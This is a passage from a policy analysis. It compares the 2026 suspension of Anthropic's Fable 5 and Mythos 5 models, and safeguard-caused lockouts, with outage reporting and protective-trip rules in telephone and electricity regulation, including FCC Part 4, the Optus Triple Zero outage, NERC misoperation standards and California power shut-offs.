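Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a limited group of US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure, according to GovConWire. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products the next day with its additional security classifier. Customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. On most subscription plans, users could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits.

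The published fix, a little strangely, had nothing to do with nationality. The new classifier applied to all users, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out. Perhaps the order singled out foreigners mainly because export controls were the legal tool available. If so, the breadth of the shutdown would look even more like an unintended result of the method.

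*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. With such checks, Americans could have kept both models in June, but everyone would have had to prove their citizenship to use a chatbot. That is a substantial burden to impose in case of a similar order.

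### What customers lost

Fable 5 was unavailable for just under 19 days. It had been on sale for only three days before that, so probably few customers had come to depend on it, and most could presumably go back to what they had used the week before. Anthropic apologized for the disruption but did not estimate the losses it caused.

The strongest claims of harm came from security professionals. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organized an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, with nearly 150 signatories. The signatories warned that the restrictions risked weakening defenders while their adversaries kept advancing, DIGIT reported. They know the field well, but their warning is a prediction and doesn't document any breach that happened because Fable 5 was off.

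The letter also contains some evidence that the loss was not large. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the signatories argued that people could get the disputed capability from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, or Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7. They added that security specialists had joked on launch day about how strict Fable 5's safeguards were. These are good reasons to think the order was unnecessary, but they also suggest that defenders could manage without Fable 5 for a few weeks.

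Losing Mythos 5 was probably worse for the few who had it, since it had fewer safeguards. Stamos said only Mythos 5 and the older Mythos Preview could carry out an attack from start to finish without help. But Anthropic had said its other models were unaffected, so its vetted partners presumably still had Mythos Preview.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, so for a while customers couldn't simply switch to the newest American rival. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) described new doubts about the reliability of American AI and an opening for Chinese companies. Hugging Face did turn to GLM-5.2 a month later, but it did so because of refusals, after Fable 5 had returned.

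### Comparing the evidence

| | Hugging Face lockout | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Safeguards on individual requests | Government order that Anthropic couldn't apply by nationality |
| Affected | One company's investigators | All users of two models |
| Length | Three or four days at most, probably far less | Just under 19 days for Fable 5 |
| Notice | None | None in practice |
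| Substitutes | GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines | Anthropic's other models and some rivals |
| Documented harm | Refused requests and a forced switch of model | Loss of access to both models |
| Harm only asserted | A slower response that favoured the attacker | Weaker cyber defence and lost trust in American AI |

The suspension affected far more people, but it's hard to say how many. Anthropic wrote of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which seems to mean the number who could have used it. The number who had used it three days after launch may have been much smaller.

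The size of an outage is also a poor guide to its importance here. If a million people had been using Fable 5, and the lockout stopped ten investigators for a full day, the suspension would total about 27 billion user-minutes and the lockout 14,400. The suspension would then be nearly two million times larger, yet most of the million could have switched to Opus 4.8, while the ten investigators would have been stuck during an emergency.

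Ordinary uptime figures don't capture either case. Anthropic's 99.36% uptime figure for claude.ai covers the 90 days to 26 August, which include the whole 19-day suspension. The suspension took up about a fifth of that period, so Anthropic clearly didn't count it as downtime. That is defensible, since the site was working and offered other models, but a customer who needed Fable 5 couldn't tell from the figure that it had been unavailable.

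Proving more than this would require private records. A Fable 5 customer would need to show a missed deadline or the cost of moving work to another model. Hugging Face would need the times of the refused requests and evidence that something went wrong before it switched to GLM-5.2. Anthropic may have had a record of the Fable requests, but it normally keeps that traffic for only 30 days, so unless it made an exception, it had deleted its copy by mid-August.

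## Telephone networks: outage reports and the duty to keep service running

American telephone companies have had to report large outages to the government since the early 1990s. In 2004 their regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), extended this duty to wireless and satellite companies and adopted a single measure of outage size for every kind of network. The current rules, known as Part 4, are in eCFR's *Disruptions to Communications*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations.

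Part 4 doesn't apply to AI services. Most of its triggers cover only telephone and paging service, so even a loss of internet access usually doesn't require a report on its own. But the FCC has had to decide how much service must be lost before a report is required and who should be told, and a rule for AI would involve the same decisions.

### How large an outage must be

The FCC defines an outage as a significant loss of users' ability to make and keep a connection because a provider's network has failed or is performing badly. Storms, software bugs and badly configured firewalls all count as causes. The general triggers contain no exemption for planned work, but operators of undersea cables get one if they warned their customers, until the work overruns. A filter that blocks a caller exactly as its designers intended probably falls outside the definition, even if the caller did nothing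 wrong, because the network has not failed or performed badly.

The main trigger has two parts. The outage must last at least 30 minutes, and it must potentially affect at least 900,000 user-minutes, which is the number of users multiplied by the length in minutes. The FCC illustrated this with 30,000 users who lose service for 30 minutes. A smaller group reaches the same total if its outage lasts longer:

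| Users affected | Time needed to reach 900,000 user-minutes |
|---:|---:|
| 30,000 | 30 minutes |
| 10,000 | 90 minutes |
| 1,000 | 15 hours |
| 10 | 62.5 days |
| 1 | 625 days |

The 30-minute minimum also excludes some very large outages. If a million people lose service for 29 minutes, the total is 29 million user-minutes, about 32 times the threshold, but the company still doesn't have to report the outage.

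A landline company counts the working telephone numbers potentially affected by an outage, whether or not anybody tried to use them. A wireless company multiplies the number of disabled cell sites by its average number of customers per site. If it has 10 million customers and 50,000 sites, the average is 200, so it would count the loss of 150 sites as affecting 30,000 people, even at three in the morning. This surely overstates how many people noticed, but a company can calculate it within minutes, without knowing who needed to make a call.

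For AI services, the threshold would be easy to reach with an ordinary outage and very hard to reach with a safeguard error. An outage as long as Anthropic's on 13 November 2026, which lasted about two and a half hours, would reach it if only 6,000 users were affected. The Hugging Face lockout would reach 1.6% of the threshold, again assuming that it blocked ten investigators for a full day.

Part 4 also has a trigger based on failed call attempts. Companies that run the switches and signalling systems connecting telephone networks must report an outage of at least 30 minutes that blocks 90,000 calls. A call counts as blocked if it didn't get through. If the company can't count blocked calls as they happen, it estimates from past traffic, and the threshold drops to 30,000, presumably because people redial when a call fails. A switch operator with no usable data must report the outage anyway,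 so it can't avoid reporting by failing to measure. The same requirement would be useful in any rule about AI refusals, since a provider might otherwise be better off not knowing how often its classifiers err.

### Emergency lines and priority users

The FCC is stricter about 911, the American emergency number. If a switch that routes 911 calls can't process them for 30 minutes, the company must report it however few people were affected. Most of the other 911 triggers keep the 900,000 user-minute minimum. They cover the loss of contact with a call centre when no other route is available for all users, and the loss of caller location data. In 2024 the FCC added similar rules for 988, the suicide and crisis line, with the same minimum.

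A company whose outage could affect a 911 or 988 facility must also notify the facility directly, as soon as possible and within 30 minutes of discovering the problem. It must do this both by telephone and in writing, unless the two have agreed on another method. The notice must include whatever the company knows about the area affected, the likely effect on calls, the cause and the expected repair time. The company must send an update within two hours of the first notice. Unlike a report that arrives a month later, these notices give the people who answer emergency calls information they can act on during the outage.

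Wireline and cable companies must report any outage lasting at least 30 minutes that potentially affects certain priority sites, regardless of the number of user-minutes affected. These sites may include major military bases, nuclear power plants and large airports. For airports, one of the alternative tests is whether the outage has received media attention that the company's reporting staff know about. Media attention is a strange measure of danger, but the general approach could suit AI well, because a list of priority users could catch a failure at one hospital that a count of users would miss.

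### Deadlines and confidentiality

The deadlines run from the moment the company discovers the outage:

| Report | Most telephone providers | Internet-based telephone providers |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to an affected 911 or 988 facility | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Notification to the FCC | 2 hours | 4 hours if emergency lines may be affected, otherwise 24 hours |
| Initial report | 72 hours | None |
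| Final report | 30 days | 30 days |

The notification needs only basic facts, such as when the outage began, where it is and how it has affected service. The final report must contain all the relevant information, and the person who files it swears that it is true. A company can withdraw a notification it filed by mistake, which makes early reporting easier because the company doesn't have to be sure about an outage two hours after finding it.

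Counting the reporting deadline from discovery gives companies with poor monitoring more time, but counting from when the outage began would punish companies for missing a deadline they didn't know about.

The FCC presumes that outage reports are confidential. State and federal agencies can apply for access to the parts that concern their area, but may publish only anonymous totals that combine at least four providers. Customers therefore can't use the reports to find out which telephone company fails most often. The FCC adopted this rule in 2004, largely out of concern that detailed reports would show attackers where networks were weak. The same concern applies to reports of a classifier's mistakes.

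### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The recent changes mostly concern disasters. During a hurricane or similar emergency, the FCC can activate a separate system in which companies report the state of their equipment daily. Companies that report on time generally don't have to file ordinary outage reports for the same area. The FCC's *Resilient Networks; Concerning Disruptions to Communications* (2025) partly granted an industry group's request to clarify what companies must do while this system is active.

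In May 2026 the FCC cut the paperwork further. According to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted Report and Order to Modernize DIRS* (2026), the order replaces several worksheets with a single form, gives companies with nothing new to report a one-click option, and ends the final report required after each disaster. Some of this had not taken effect by July, when tlp.law's *FCC Publishes Report and Order to Modernize DIRS in Federal Register* (2026) noted that one provision still needed approval from the White House budget office.

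None of these changes affected the thresholds for ordinary outages. As of August 2026, the FCC had last amended the section that sets them in January 2024, when it added the crisis line.

### Permission to stop a service

The FCC's outage-reporting rules set deadlines for reports but not for repairs, so a carrier whose customers have no telephone service for a month still complies with the rules if it files on time.

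The duty to keep service running comes from section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934. A carrier may not "discontinue, reduce, or impair service to a community, or part of a community" until the FCC certifies that this won't harm the public's present or future convenience and necessity. Carriers have traditionally had to notify their customers and apply to the FCC, giving people a chance to object. The FCC can authorize temporary or emergency cuts without the full procedure.

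A carrier can't apply for section 214 permission before a cable breaks, but it may need permission if it then decides not to restore the old service. After Hurricane Sandy destroyed the copper telephone lines on Fire Island, New York, in 2012, Verizon wanted to replace them with a wireless service instead of repairing them. Because this would have permanently changed the island's service, Verizon had to apply under section 214. Residents complained that the wireless service was worse, and in 2013 Verizon withdrew the application for the island and installed fibre. Outage reporting could have recorded the damage, but it wouldn't have required Verizon to get permission before abandoning the old service.

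The protection covers only a community or part of one, so a carrier doesn't need a certificate to disconnect a single customer over an unpaid bill. The FCC has been making it easier to retire old networks. In March 2026, the FCC (2026) decided that once it has approved a carrier's application to discontinue an old service, a state can't force the carrier to keep the network running.

If a similar law covered AI, Anthropic would need permission to retire an old model and, unless the law had an emergency exception, to switch off a dangerous one. Under a reporting rule, it could act first and explain afterwards.

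### Availability in Europe and payments in Britain

Article 108 of the European Electronic Communications Code, the EU's main telecoms law since 2018, requires member states to ensure the "fullest possible availability" of voice and internet access services in a catastrophic network breakdown or in cases of force majeure (events beyond anyone's control). They must also ensure that voice providers take all necessary measures to keep access to emergency services uninterrupted.

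Article 108 covers internet access, which the FCC's main trigger leaves out, and it concerns providing service rather than reporting outages, as Part 4 does. But the general duty falls on governments and applies only in extreme situations, and "fullest possible" is open to wide interpretation. It would do little for someone whose provider wrongly cut them off under normal conditions. Separate EU legislation covers reports of cybersecurity incidents.

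In January 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Code with a Digital Networks Act. As a regulation, it would apply in every member state without national laws to implement it. The European Parliament and the member states have to approve it first, and Article 108 stays in force until a replacement takes effect.

In Britain, most of the large broadband and landline companies automatically compensate individual customers for slow repairs under a voluntary scheme overseen by Ofcom, the communications regulator. If a company hasn't fully restored a service within two full working days of hearing about the fault, it owes the customer a fixed amount for each further day. The rate was £9.98 a day from April 2025, with £31.19 for a missed engineer's appointment and £6.24 a day for a late start to a new service. The amounts rise each April with the previous October's inflation, which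 was 3.6% in 2025. That would put the daily payment for slow repairs at about £10.34 from April 2026.

The customer doesn't have to prove that the company was careless or that the loss of service cost them anything. A household that waited ten days beyond the first two working days would get about £103, even if no other household was affected.

The payment is also fixed, so a business that lost a large order gets the same £10 a day as somebody who was on holiday, and carriers' contracts usually limit what else the business can recover. The scheme leaves out mobile service. It also wouldn't help with most of the AI losses described so far, because a two-hour outage or a refused question would be over long before the payments began.

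### The Optus outage

The most serious recent case comes from Australia, where the emergency number is 000, or Triple Zero. Around 12 am on 18 September 2025, work began at Optus, the country's second-largest carrier, to upgrade a firewall, a device that filters network traffic for security. For almost 14 hours, most Triple Zero calls through the affected part of its network failed. The outage covered South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales. The Department of Infrastructure's *DITRDCSA Opening Statement* to a parliamentary inquiry linked the failure to three deaths.

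Optus's board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, a former senior public official. TelSoc's *News and Events* carries a detailed summary of it by the trade newsletter CommsDay. None of the six earlier upgrades to this type of firewall had involved isolating the equipment, meaning taking it out of service during the work. This time an Optus engineer decided to isolate it "to err on the side of caution". Isolation is safe only if someone first diverts the traffic that would normally pass through the equipment. Nokia, the contractor doing the work, chose a 2022 procedure that didn't automatically include the diversion, and three reviewers failed to notice.

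Ordinary calls failed briefly until phones switched to another route. Each emergency call, however, needed a new registration with the network, and most never got one. Of the 605 attempted emergency calls, 455 (about 75%) failed. Of the 150 that connected, 84 took another route within Optus and 66 went through a rival's network, which phones are supposed to try when their own network can't carry an emergency call.

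An earlier safety fix may have made things worse. Optus had shortened a timer from 600 seconds to 10 because regulators were worried that some Google phones couldn't retry a failed emergency call. The change was meant to make phones try again sooner, but according to the review, it seems to have made them less likely to switch to another network. Optus has since gone back to 600 seconds.

The outage lasted so long mainly because nobody at Optus realized what was happening. Alerts started within minutes, but Nokia attributed the first one to the planned work. Optus monitored the success rate of Triple Zero calls only for the whole country, which hid a failure in a few states. From 10:13 am, five customers told Optus they couldn't get through to Triple Zero, but staff followed a script about immediate danger and didn't pass the reports on. Optus tested the service only after the South Australian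 ambulance service got in touch at 1:31 pm.

Optus then told the government that the outage had affected up to 10 calls. The Department of Infrastructure says it did not learn the full extent until about 3:30 the next afternoon. The outage had affected more than 40 times as many calls as Optus first estimated, which is a good reason to require a later report as well as a quick one.

The death toll is also less certain than the call counts. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* noted that early accounts linked four deaths to the outage. The department said there were three, and Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) reported two after the review came out. It is hard to establish that someone would have lived if a call had connected, and the same would be true if an AI system refused to help in an emergency.

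An outage like this one would easily have met the FCC's size threshold, even though it stopped only 455 calls. A 14-hour outage reaches 900,000 user-minutes if it potentially affects at least 1,072 people. The two-hour deadline wouldn't have helped much, because it runs from when the company discovers the outage, and Optus took more than 13 hours to discover this one.

### Was it a safeguard failure?

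The emergency calls failed because people isolated the firewall without diverting its traffic. In that respect the outage was a maintenance error and not a false positive, since the firewall didn't mistake a call for an attack. But isolating the firewall was itself a precaution, and it went too far. If such a precaution counts as a safeguard, the outage was at least partly wrongful unavailability.

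The Australian authorities didn't need to settle this. They treated the event as an outage because emergency calls had failed. A security device was involved, but that didn't excuse Optus or put the case under different rules. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) responded that carriers must carry emergency calls successfully "at all times".

The explanation for the failure is more disputed. The review found at least ten mistakes and blamed a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), by an engineer who writes about software failures, objects that the review hardly examines why these choices made sense to people at the time. The staff who did the upgrade followed the procedure they had been given, which was the wrong one. The criticism seems fair, because a report that lists "human error" as the cause would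 satisfy many reporting rules without helping another company avoid the same failure.

### What Australia did next

In July 2026, ACMA (2026) took Optus to the Federal Court. It alleges that the company breached two obligations on 1,005 occasions, by failing to give callers access to the emergency service and failing to carry their calls to it. This is a count of alleged breaches, not callers, which is presumably why it is so much higher than 455. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 for each breach, or about A$251 million in total, though courts seldom impose penalties close to the maximum. Optus had already paid more than A$12 million in penalties for emergency-call failures and related breaches in a November 2023 outage.

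Parliament also raised the maximum penalties for later breaches and gave legal standing to a Triple Zero Custodian, an official body that oversees the whole emergency-call system. The law took effect on 31 October 2025. The Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero Custodian—Progress Report* (2026) dates the Custodian's creation to March 2025 and the drafting of the bill to the middle of that year, so the law wasn't purely a response to the September outage.

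New emergency-call rules started the next day. According to ACMA, carriers must now test that emergency calls get through, including over a rival's network, and must report to the government after a major outage that disrupts those calls. They must also "wilt" any cell site that has lost its link to the core network, meaning stop it from broadcasting. A site that keeps broadcasting without that link can keep phones connected to it when they would otherwise look for another network, so shutting it down improves a caller's chance of getting through.

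Australia also differs from the United States in making outage records public. Under ACMA's *Industry rules for outage registers*, carriers must publish a downloadable record of each significant outage that ended on or after 31 March 2026. The record includes the times, areas, number of services affected and cause. ACMA's *New telco transparency rules now in force* (2026) describes the required cause as "high-level". That much detail may be enough to compare carriers without giving attackers much help.

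The thresholds are lower in places with few alternatives. ACMA counts an outage as major if it affects 100,000 or more services. A local outage is significant if it affects 250 services in a remote area for three hours, or 1,000 in a regional area for six. The remote threshold equals 45,000 user-minutes, a twentieth of the FCC's.

It is too early to say whether all this has made the network more reliable. In September 2026 another Optus outage affected three states for 76 minutes, according to CNA's *Australia vows to bolster resilience of telco networks after Singtel-owned Optus outage* (2026). Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026) reports that it blocked 46 emergency calls. Optus restored service far sooner than in 2025, but one more outage isn't much evidence either way.

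### Customers the thresholds miss

Outage rules work well for failures that affect many people at once. If a carrier wrongly blocked a single customer, the block would have to last 625 days to reach the FCC's threshold, and even then it might not qualify, because the network could be working normally. A thousand such blocks in different places wouldn't clearly count as one outage either, unless they all had the same cause. Mistaken refusals by an AI classifier are usually scattered like this.

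Telephone regulators have dealt with some of these customers separately. In 2020 the FCC adopted rules for phone companies that block suspected robocalls. A company that blocks calls based on statistical patterns must offer a contact point where callers can dispute a mistaken block, and give them at least a status update within 24 hours. This is probably a closer match for a classifier's false positives than anything in Part 4, because it applies however few calls are blocked and requires the company to respond to the caller rather than report to the regulator.

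Australia has a much larger example. Some older phones could reach Triple Zero only over 3G networks, which carriers closed in 2024. The government was worried that people would discover this in an emergency, so it had carriers identify these phones, warn their owners and cut off service. The Department of Infrastructure's *Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026) reports that around 276,000 were blocked immediately after the 3G shutdown. That is well over the threshold of 100,000 services for a major outage, but the government treated the cut-offs as compliance with a safety rule.

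Most of those blocks were probably correct, since the phones couldn't call for help. But carriers must also withdraw service when they can't verify that a foreign version of a phone makes emergency calls properly, even if the almost identical Australian version is approved. Some of these phones may work properly, in which case their owners have lost all their ordinary calls because of a mistaken block. A record of network outages wouldn't show this.

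The same submission describes how one failed call led to the discovery of a wider fault. On 24 September 2025, a Triple Zero call from a Samsung phone failed in Wentworth Falls, New South Wales, because the phone's software was outdated. The carriers had detected no outage. A person had died, though the department couldn't establish whether the call came before or after the death. The Custodian pressed the carrier and ACMA for more information because it was concerned that other handsets had the same problem. The carriers found a fault in a number of older Samsung models that could stop emergency calls when only Vodafone's network was available. A software update could fix many of the phones, but carriers expected to block about 49,000 that it couldn't fix.

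## Electricity: measuring interruptions and reporting protective shut-offs

Electricity regulators count every interruption longer than a few minutes, even if it affects only one customer, whereas telephone outage rules mostly leave such cases out. The industry also keeps separate records of times the grid's protective devices operated incorrectly, and California requires utilities to report when they cut power on purpose. The records of incorrect operations are probably the closest existing precedent for counting a classifier's false positives.

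### Minutes lost per customer

Power companies mostly use three measures, which the engineering association IEEE has standardized:

- SAIDI (System Average Interruption Duration Index) = customer-minutes lost ÷ customers served
- SAIFI (System Average Interruption Frequency Index) = customer interruptions ÷ customers served
- CAIDI (Customer Average Interruption Duration Index) = SAIDI ÷ SAIFI

Suppose a company serves 10,000 customers and has two interruptions in a year. One cuts off 2,000 customers for an hour and the other cuts off 500 customers for four hours, so each adds up to 120,000 customer-minutes. SAIDI is 240,000 ÷ 10,000, or 24 minutes. SAIFI is 2,500 ÷ 10,000, or 0.25 interruptions per customer. CAIDI is 24 ÷ 0.25, or 96 minutes, which is the average length of an interruption for the customers who had one.

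CAIDI can mislead when used alone. If the company had prevented the one-hour interruption, CAIDI would have risen to 240 minutes even though service would have improved.

SAIDI uses the same arithmetic as the FCC's user-minutes, but without a minimum size for an interruption. If an AI provider wrongly blocked a thousand users for an hour each, that would add 60,000 user-minutes, whether or not the blocks had a common cause. But in a service with a million users, those blocks would raise SAIDI by less than four seconds. The IEEE measures also leave out interruptions of five minutes or less, so a refusal that the user got around by rewording the question wouldn't count.

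### Targets, payments and storms

In Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem gives each local network company yearly targets for interruptions and minutes without power. A company may collect more money from customers if it beats its targets and must collect less if it misses them.

A company can meet an average target while a few customers wait days for repairs, so some regulators also guarantee payments to individuals. Michigan's rules give customers an automatic credit if their power stays off for more than 16 hours in normal conditions, 48 hours after a moderate storm, or 96 hours after a very large one. The credit started at $35 a day in 2023 and rises with inflation.

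Regulators often exclude the worst days from the targets. Under the IEEE method, a company takes the logarithms of its daily SAIDI values for the past five years and finds their average and standard deviation. A day counts as a major event if the logarithm of its SAIDI is more than 2.5 standard deviations above that average. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, this happens on about 2.3 days a year.

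In the example above, a storm that cut off 6,000 customers for 1,000 minutes would raise SAIDI from 24 minutes to 624. Nobody could then tell from the total whether the company had maintained its lines well that year. But excluding the storm leaves out the worst day for customers. According to the US Energy Information Administration, the average American customer was without power for about 11 hours in 2024, mostly because of hurricanes. Without major events, the average is usually around two hours.

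Publishing both figures solves most of this problem. Anthropic's uptime figure had no companion that counted the Fable 5 suspension.

### How protective relays work

SAIDI treats a fallen tree and a mistaken protective shut-off alike. To separate them, somebody has to examine what the protective equipment did.

A protective relay measures current and voltage and signals a circuit breaker to open when it detects a fault, such as a short circuit. One common type compares the current entering a transformer with the current leaving it, after adjusting for the change in voltage. In a healthy transformer the two nearly match. A large difference suggests that current is leaking inside the transformer, so the relay disconnects it within a fraction of a second.

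The engineer who sets the relay has to decide how large a difference to tolerate. If the setting is too sensitive, the relay will disconnect healthy equipment, and if it isn't sensitive enough, a fault can burn longer. Engineers call a relay "dependable" if it trips when it should and "secure" if it doesn't trip when it shouldn't. A secure relay therefore has few false positives, which is nearly the opposite of what most people would mean by a secure AI model.

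An unnecessary trip can be dangerous too. The *2026 RF Protection Workshop Presentations* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the six regional bodies that oversee the North American grid, describe a blackout in Brazil on 15 August 2023. It began when a logic error caused the protection on a 500-kilovolt line to misoperate. About half a second later, another protective scheme opened four more lines. The disturbance spread until automatic systems had disconnected 31% of the country's load to save the rest of the grid.

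The presenter works for a company that sells relays, but he didn't blame the relay alone. Brazil's grid operator found that wind and solar farms had supported the voltage far less than their owners' models predicted. With better support, the grid might well have survived the first mistake.

### What counts as a misoperation

NERC, which sets reliability standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada, has had a standard on these mistakes since 2005. The current version, *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction* (PRC-004), took effect in the United States in April 2021. It applies to companies that own transmission lines, power plants or certain distribution equipment.

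PRC-004 defines a misoperation as a failure of protection "to operate as intended for protection purposes". This includes failing to trip, tripping so slowly that other equipment's protection also operates, and tripping unnecessarily. NERC splits each type by whether the grid had a fault at the time, which makes six categories.

Owners judge all the protection on a piece of equipment together. If one relay misses a fault but another catches it, there is no misoperation. A similar rule for AI would apply to the combined result of a provider's classifiers, so a false alarm in Fable 5's first check wouldn't count as a misoperation if the second check cleared the request.

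The definition of a misoperation excludes trips that on-site workers cause during testing or repairs when there is no electrical fault. A telephone rule with the same exemption might not have covered the Optus outage, which began during an upgrade.

The words "as intended" create a bigger difficulty. In one of NERC's examples, an owner deliberately sets a line's relay to cover part of a neighbouring transformer because this protects the line faster. If the relay then trips for a fault in the transformer, it has worked as intended and the owner has nothing to correct. Anthropic similarly set Fable 5's security classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. Under a rule copied word for word from PRC-004, Anthropic could argue that none of those blocks were misoperations. A useful rule for AI would have to define a mistake by what the user asked for, regardless of how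 the provider set the classifier.

### The review and its deadlines

A review starts whenever a protection system opens a breaker, or when someone has to open one because the protection system failed. This happens even if nobody complains or loses power. Often nobody loses power, because electricity can reach customers by another route.

| What the owner must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Decide whether its protection misoperated | 120 days after the breaker opened |
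| Notify other owners who may be responsible | 120 days after the breaker opened |
| Finish its own review, if another owner notified it | 60 days after the notice or 120 days after the breaker opened, whichever is later |
| Write a corrective action plan, or explain why it won't act | 60 days after first finding a cause |
| Carry out the plan | The plan's own timetable |

The plan must come with an assessment of whether the same problem could affect the owner's equipment elsewhere. Such an assessment seems especially useful for AI, where a provider may use the same classifier in several products.

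A misoperation isn't itself a violation of PRC-004, but failing to review the event or correct the problem is. Taking 121 days to finish the first review is a violation of the lowest severity, and taking more than 180 days is a violation of the highest. This gives owners less reason to hide mistakes than a fine for every misoperation would.

Owners don't always find the cause, and the deadline for a corrective plan doesn't start until they do. Earlier versions of PRC-004 required them to keep investigating at regular intervals, but NERC dropped that requirement from the current version. In 2025, 17% of misoperations in the Texas region had no known cause.

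PRC-004 requires owners to keep evidence of their reviews, and NERC collects the statistics through a separate mandatory data request. FERC, the federal energy regulator, quoted NERC as saying that reducing the risk required consistent data as well as corrections by individual owners. Texas RE, the regional body for most of Texas, treats individual submissions as confidential, but the totals are public.

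Other engineers check some of the data. According to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025), a committee reviews its region's reports every quarter and sends back comments. Owners often choose not to make the suggested corrections, or forget to update a report after finding the real cause. Misoperations in the region fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024. ReliabilityFirst believes the reviews helped, which is plausible, but companies were also replacing old equipment during those years.

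### How often protection fails

The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations divided by the number of times protection operated. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) lists 1,085 misoperations and 19,370 operations across North America in 2024, a rate of 5.6%, down from 6.4% in 2020.

More recent regional figures are mixed. In the western grid, the rate was 4.3% in the last quarter of 2025, according to WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*. In Texas, the annual rate rose from 4.6% in 2024 to 6.0% in 2025. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) describes this as still below NERC's overall rate. If that comparison uses NERC's 2025 rate, the overall rate must have been above 6% that year.

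The misoperation rate only approximates a false-positive rate, because misoperations also include failures to trip and delayed trips. But Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category. So roughly 19 out of 20 disconnections by protection systems are correct, whereas most of an AI classifier's blocks can be mistakes.

The misoperation rate can also rise when the grid has fewer faults. ReliabilityFirst's rates tend to be higher in autumn and winter, when there is less lightning and so fewer faults that cause correct trips. The Northeast's rate reached 12% in 2024, when the region had more misoperations than usual but also fewer operations, perhaps partly because companies had trimmed more trees. Likewise, if attackers gave up on a well-protected AI model, a larger share of its blocks would be mistakes even if the number of mistakes stayed the same.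 A provider should therefore publish the number of mistaken blocks and the total number of requests along with any percentage.

NERC also scores each misoperation's likely effect on the grid from about 0.30 to 1.0, based on the voltage, the equipment, the cause and the type of error. One of the highest scores in ReliabilityFirst's region, 0.94, went to a failure to disconnect a generator during a fault. That failure could have wrecked the generator. An unknown cause raises the score because the problem may happen again. The score estimates danger to the grid, not harm to customers, so it wouldn't transfer directly to AI. But an AI provider could give a mistaken block in a hospital more weight than one in a casual chat.

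WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) attributes 57% of the western grid's misoperations to human error, including 41% to incorrect settings. Setting errors rose by 60% in a year while the overall misoperation rate fell to its lowest in five years, so the increase would not have been visible without a breakdown by cause. WECC suggests that unfamiliar new relays and the loss of experienced staff may be responsible for the increase.

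### California's fire-prevention shut-offs

In dry, windy weather, a damaged power line can start a wildfire, so California's utilities sometimes switch lines off in advance. This is called a "public safety power shut-off". NERC noted that dry conditions led to frequent shut-offs from June 2024.

In 2009 the California Public Utilities Commission rejected a shut-off plan from San Diego Gas & Electric because the company hadn't shown that the benefits outweighed the harm to people without power. In 2012 the commission set conditions under which the company could use shut-offs, and in 2018 it extended the rules to the state's other investor-owned electric utilities.

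A utility may shut off power only as a last resort. It must consider alternatives, and must reasonably believe that strong winds pose an imminent and significant risk of damaging its lines when the fire danger is extreme. Afterwards, it must show that the shut-off was necessary.

When the weather forecast allows, the utility gives emergency services, local governments and critical facilities 48 to 72 hours' notice of a shut-off, and other customers 24 to 48 hours. It should warn people again one to four hours beforehand, then tell them when the power goes off and when it is about to return.

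The utility must report to the Commission within ten business days after the shut-off ends. The report covers the weather, the customers affected, the alternatives considered and any damage that crews found on the lines. It must also explain why the benefit of the shut-off outweighed the risks to the public, and account for notification errors, such as warning people who kept their power or failing to warn people who lost it.

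The inspection gives some idea of what would have happened without the shut-off. If crews find a branch lying across a line, the line might have started a fire had it been live. If they find nothing, the shut-off may still have been reasonable given the forecast.

In October 2019 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the main utility in northern California, began three large shut-offs to prevent wildfires, one of which affected more than 900,000 customer accounts. A high-voltage line that PG&E had left on still started the Kincade Fire, which burned about 78,000 acres.

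In September 2021 the Commission penalized PG&E $106 million for its handling of these shut-offs. It subtracted $86 million the company had already credited to customers, which left about $20 million. PG&E's website had failed for much of one shut-off, its outage maps were inaccurate, and it had not given advance notice to about 50,000 customers, or to about 1,100 customers registered as having medical needs.

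The Commission penalized PG&E for carrying out the shut-offs badly, but didn't conclude that it should have left the power on. In a separate decision that June, the Commission found that the state's three largest private utilities had failed to weigh the harm to the public properly. Until they could show improvement, it barred them from charging customers more to recover revenue lost in future shut-offs, which gave them a financial reason to keep shut-offs small.

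These rules are a better template for withdrawing a whole AI model than for handling a classifier's mistakes. Fable 5's customers got no such notice in June, and neither Anthropic nor the government had to publish an estimate of the harm.

PG&E also uses a measure that is closer to a broad classifier. Since 2021 it has used much more sensitive protection settings on many local lines in fire-prone areas, so that power goes off within a tenth of a second if a branch touches a wire. The company credits this change with cutting fires started by those lines by roughly two-thirds. The change also causes outages that the company can't announce in advance. PRC-004 generally doesn't cover local lines like these, and even if it did, most of the extra trips would count as intended.

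### Comparing relays with AI classifiers

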